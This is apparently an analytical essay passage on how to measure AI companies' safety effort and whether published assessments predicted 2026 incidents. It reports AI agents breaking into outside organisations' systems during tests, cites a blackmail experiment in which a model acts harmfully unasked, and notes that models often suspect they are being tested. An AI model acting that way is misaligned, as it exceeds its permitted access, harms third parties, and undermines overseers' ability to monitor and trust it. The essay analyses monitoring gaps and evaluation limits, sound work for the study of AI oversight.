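People often ask how much a company spends on safety, because money and staff are harder to fake than good intentions. But developers don't report safety staff or compute using a common definition, so little comparable information exists, and most public figures come from former employees or outside estimates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in August 2024 that a group of about 30 people working on the risks of very advanced AI had shrunk to about 16. OpenAI had said after disbanding its Superalignment team that it was integrating the work across its research. Both statements could be true, and an outsider would need to know what the remaining people were working on to judge whether safety had suffered.

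A developer can easily change what it counts as "safety" work. Suppose it has 1,000 researchers, 50 of whom work on safety. If it starts counting another 100 who reduce factual errors in its chatbot, the share rises from 5% to 15% without anyone changing jobs. The new definition has some basis, since errors can hurt people, but customers would have demanded fewer errors anyway.

Ren and colleagues describe the same problem in research papers. They argue that people often accept work as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it, even when it would be an ordinary capabilities paper if framed slightly differently. Companies want to look responsible, and academics may want grants for safety research, so both have reasons to use the label. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that only about 2% of AI papers published between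 2017 and 2022 concerned safety. That supports the view that the field was small, but a different definition of safety research could change the figure a great deal.

Computers keep records of the jobs they run, so compute is easier to measure precisely. But someone still has to decide which jobs count as safety work, as the argument over OpenAI's 20% compute pledge showed. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell, and a company that counts all of that training as safety work can report a much higher percentage.

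Resource counts are more useful for spotting cuts in safety work than for confirming increases. A company that cuts a clearly defined team by half has probably reduced the work that team did, but one that doubles its "safety staff" may only have reclassified existing employees. An auditor could fix the definition of safety work at the start of the year, list the projects that met it, and check at the end of the year what resources each project had received.

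### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during misconfigured tests. These incidents allow a rough check of what people had published beforehand.

The companies' main published conclusions about risk were reassuring but narrow. Anthropic's first report on sabotage, in October 2025, found a very low but not completely negligible risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. METR concluded in August 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage or by copying itself and escaping control. The incidents don't refute either conclusion, because both assessments concerned earlier models and neither company's incident was a catastrophe. But the conclusions covered only catastrophic risk, so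 they gave no assurance that models wouldn't break into someone's computers, as happened in the incidents.

Assessments of capability gave a better warning. NDTV reports that in April Anthropic released its model Mythos only to a handful of trusted organisations because the model could find security weaknesses. Anyone who read about this knew that Anthropic's models could be dangerous in this way. But the restriction was meant to prevent misuse by customers and did not cover tests inside the company, where the breaches began.

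OpenAI's framework had also named a relevant danger, undermining safeguards, and Stelling and colleagues credited it with separating the risks of autonomous AI into such categories. But they gave OpenAI only 30% for its measures against loss of control, the best score of the 12 companies. OpenAI had described what such measures should achieve but had not shown that they achieved it. In hindsight, this criticism is one of the more impressive warnings because it identified specific evidence that was missing.

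However, nine of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on the same measures, so the warning applied to most of them. When low scores are this common, they can correctly warn of a safety failure at one company but don't help anyone decide which company to scrutinize first.

The overall grades were much less helpful. When the Future of Life Institute published its index in early July, Anthropic and OpenAI ranked first and second. Both grades were mediocre, so the institute hadn't called either company safe. But anyone using the ranking to predict where the next serious incident would occur would have looked at xAI or Mistral first.

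Most agent benchmarks couldn't have shown what would happen either. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examined 40 of them and found that 26 give the agent only a restricted set of tools, while 13 allow open-ended tools or let it plan for itself. A test can't show that an agent would leave its test environment if there is no way out. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests measure a different danger, that a user will ask for something terrible. Laboratory experiments like the blackmail scenario came closer because they showed that a model might do something harmful that nobody had asked for, but their results are weaker evidence because the model often suspected it was being tested.

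The share of agent activity that OpenAI was monitoring would perhaps have been the most informative figure. OpenAI's later replay of the incident suggests that broader monitoring would have raised the alarm well before the break-in. If OpenAI had published a figure well below 100%, outsiders would have known that some activity went unmonitored, though not that an incident was imminent. The equivalent for Anthropic would be the share of tests in which someone confirmed beforehand that the model couldn't reach real systems.

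### Why two companies' incidents can't settle it

Scoring each measure by whether it predicted the incidents can be badly misleading. Suppose two of nine ranked companies had an incident. If the ranking had no connection with incidents, the chance that those two would be the top two is 1 in 36, or about 2.8%. By the usual 5% standard, finding them at the top would be statistically significant evidence that good safety grades make incidents more likely.

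Having more recorded incidents is weak evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI are less careful than their competitors. They build some of the most capable models and probably run more demanding tests on them than most competitors, so there are more opportunities for something to go wrong. They also disclose more, whereas a company that doesn't look for breaches, or doesn't report them, will have a clean record. Disclosure raises a company's grade on the index, but it also makes the company's incidents easier to count.

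Suppose a careful developer runs its agents for 10 million hours a year and has 0.2 serious incidents per million hours, while a careless one runs its agents for one million hours and has one serious incident per million hours. The careful developer should expect two incidents a year, while the careless developer should expect one and has about a 37% chance of having none. Anyone comparing the totals would usually conclude that the careless developer was safer.

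Hindsight also makes it easy to find a measure that seems to have predicted the break-in. Among the 65 SaferAI criteria, the 37 indicators of the AI Safety Index and hundreds of benchmarks, a few would appear to predict it just by chance. A fairer test would be to write down in advance which measure should predict which kind of incident, then count incidents at all the companies using one definition and divide by hours of use. As with refineries, it might take dozens of incidents to get a meaningful answer.
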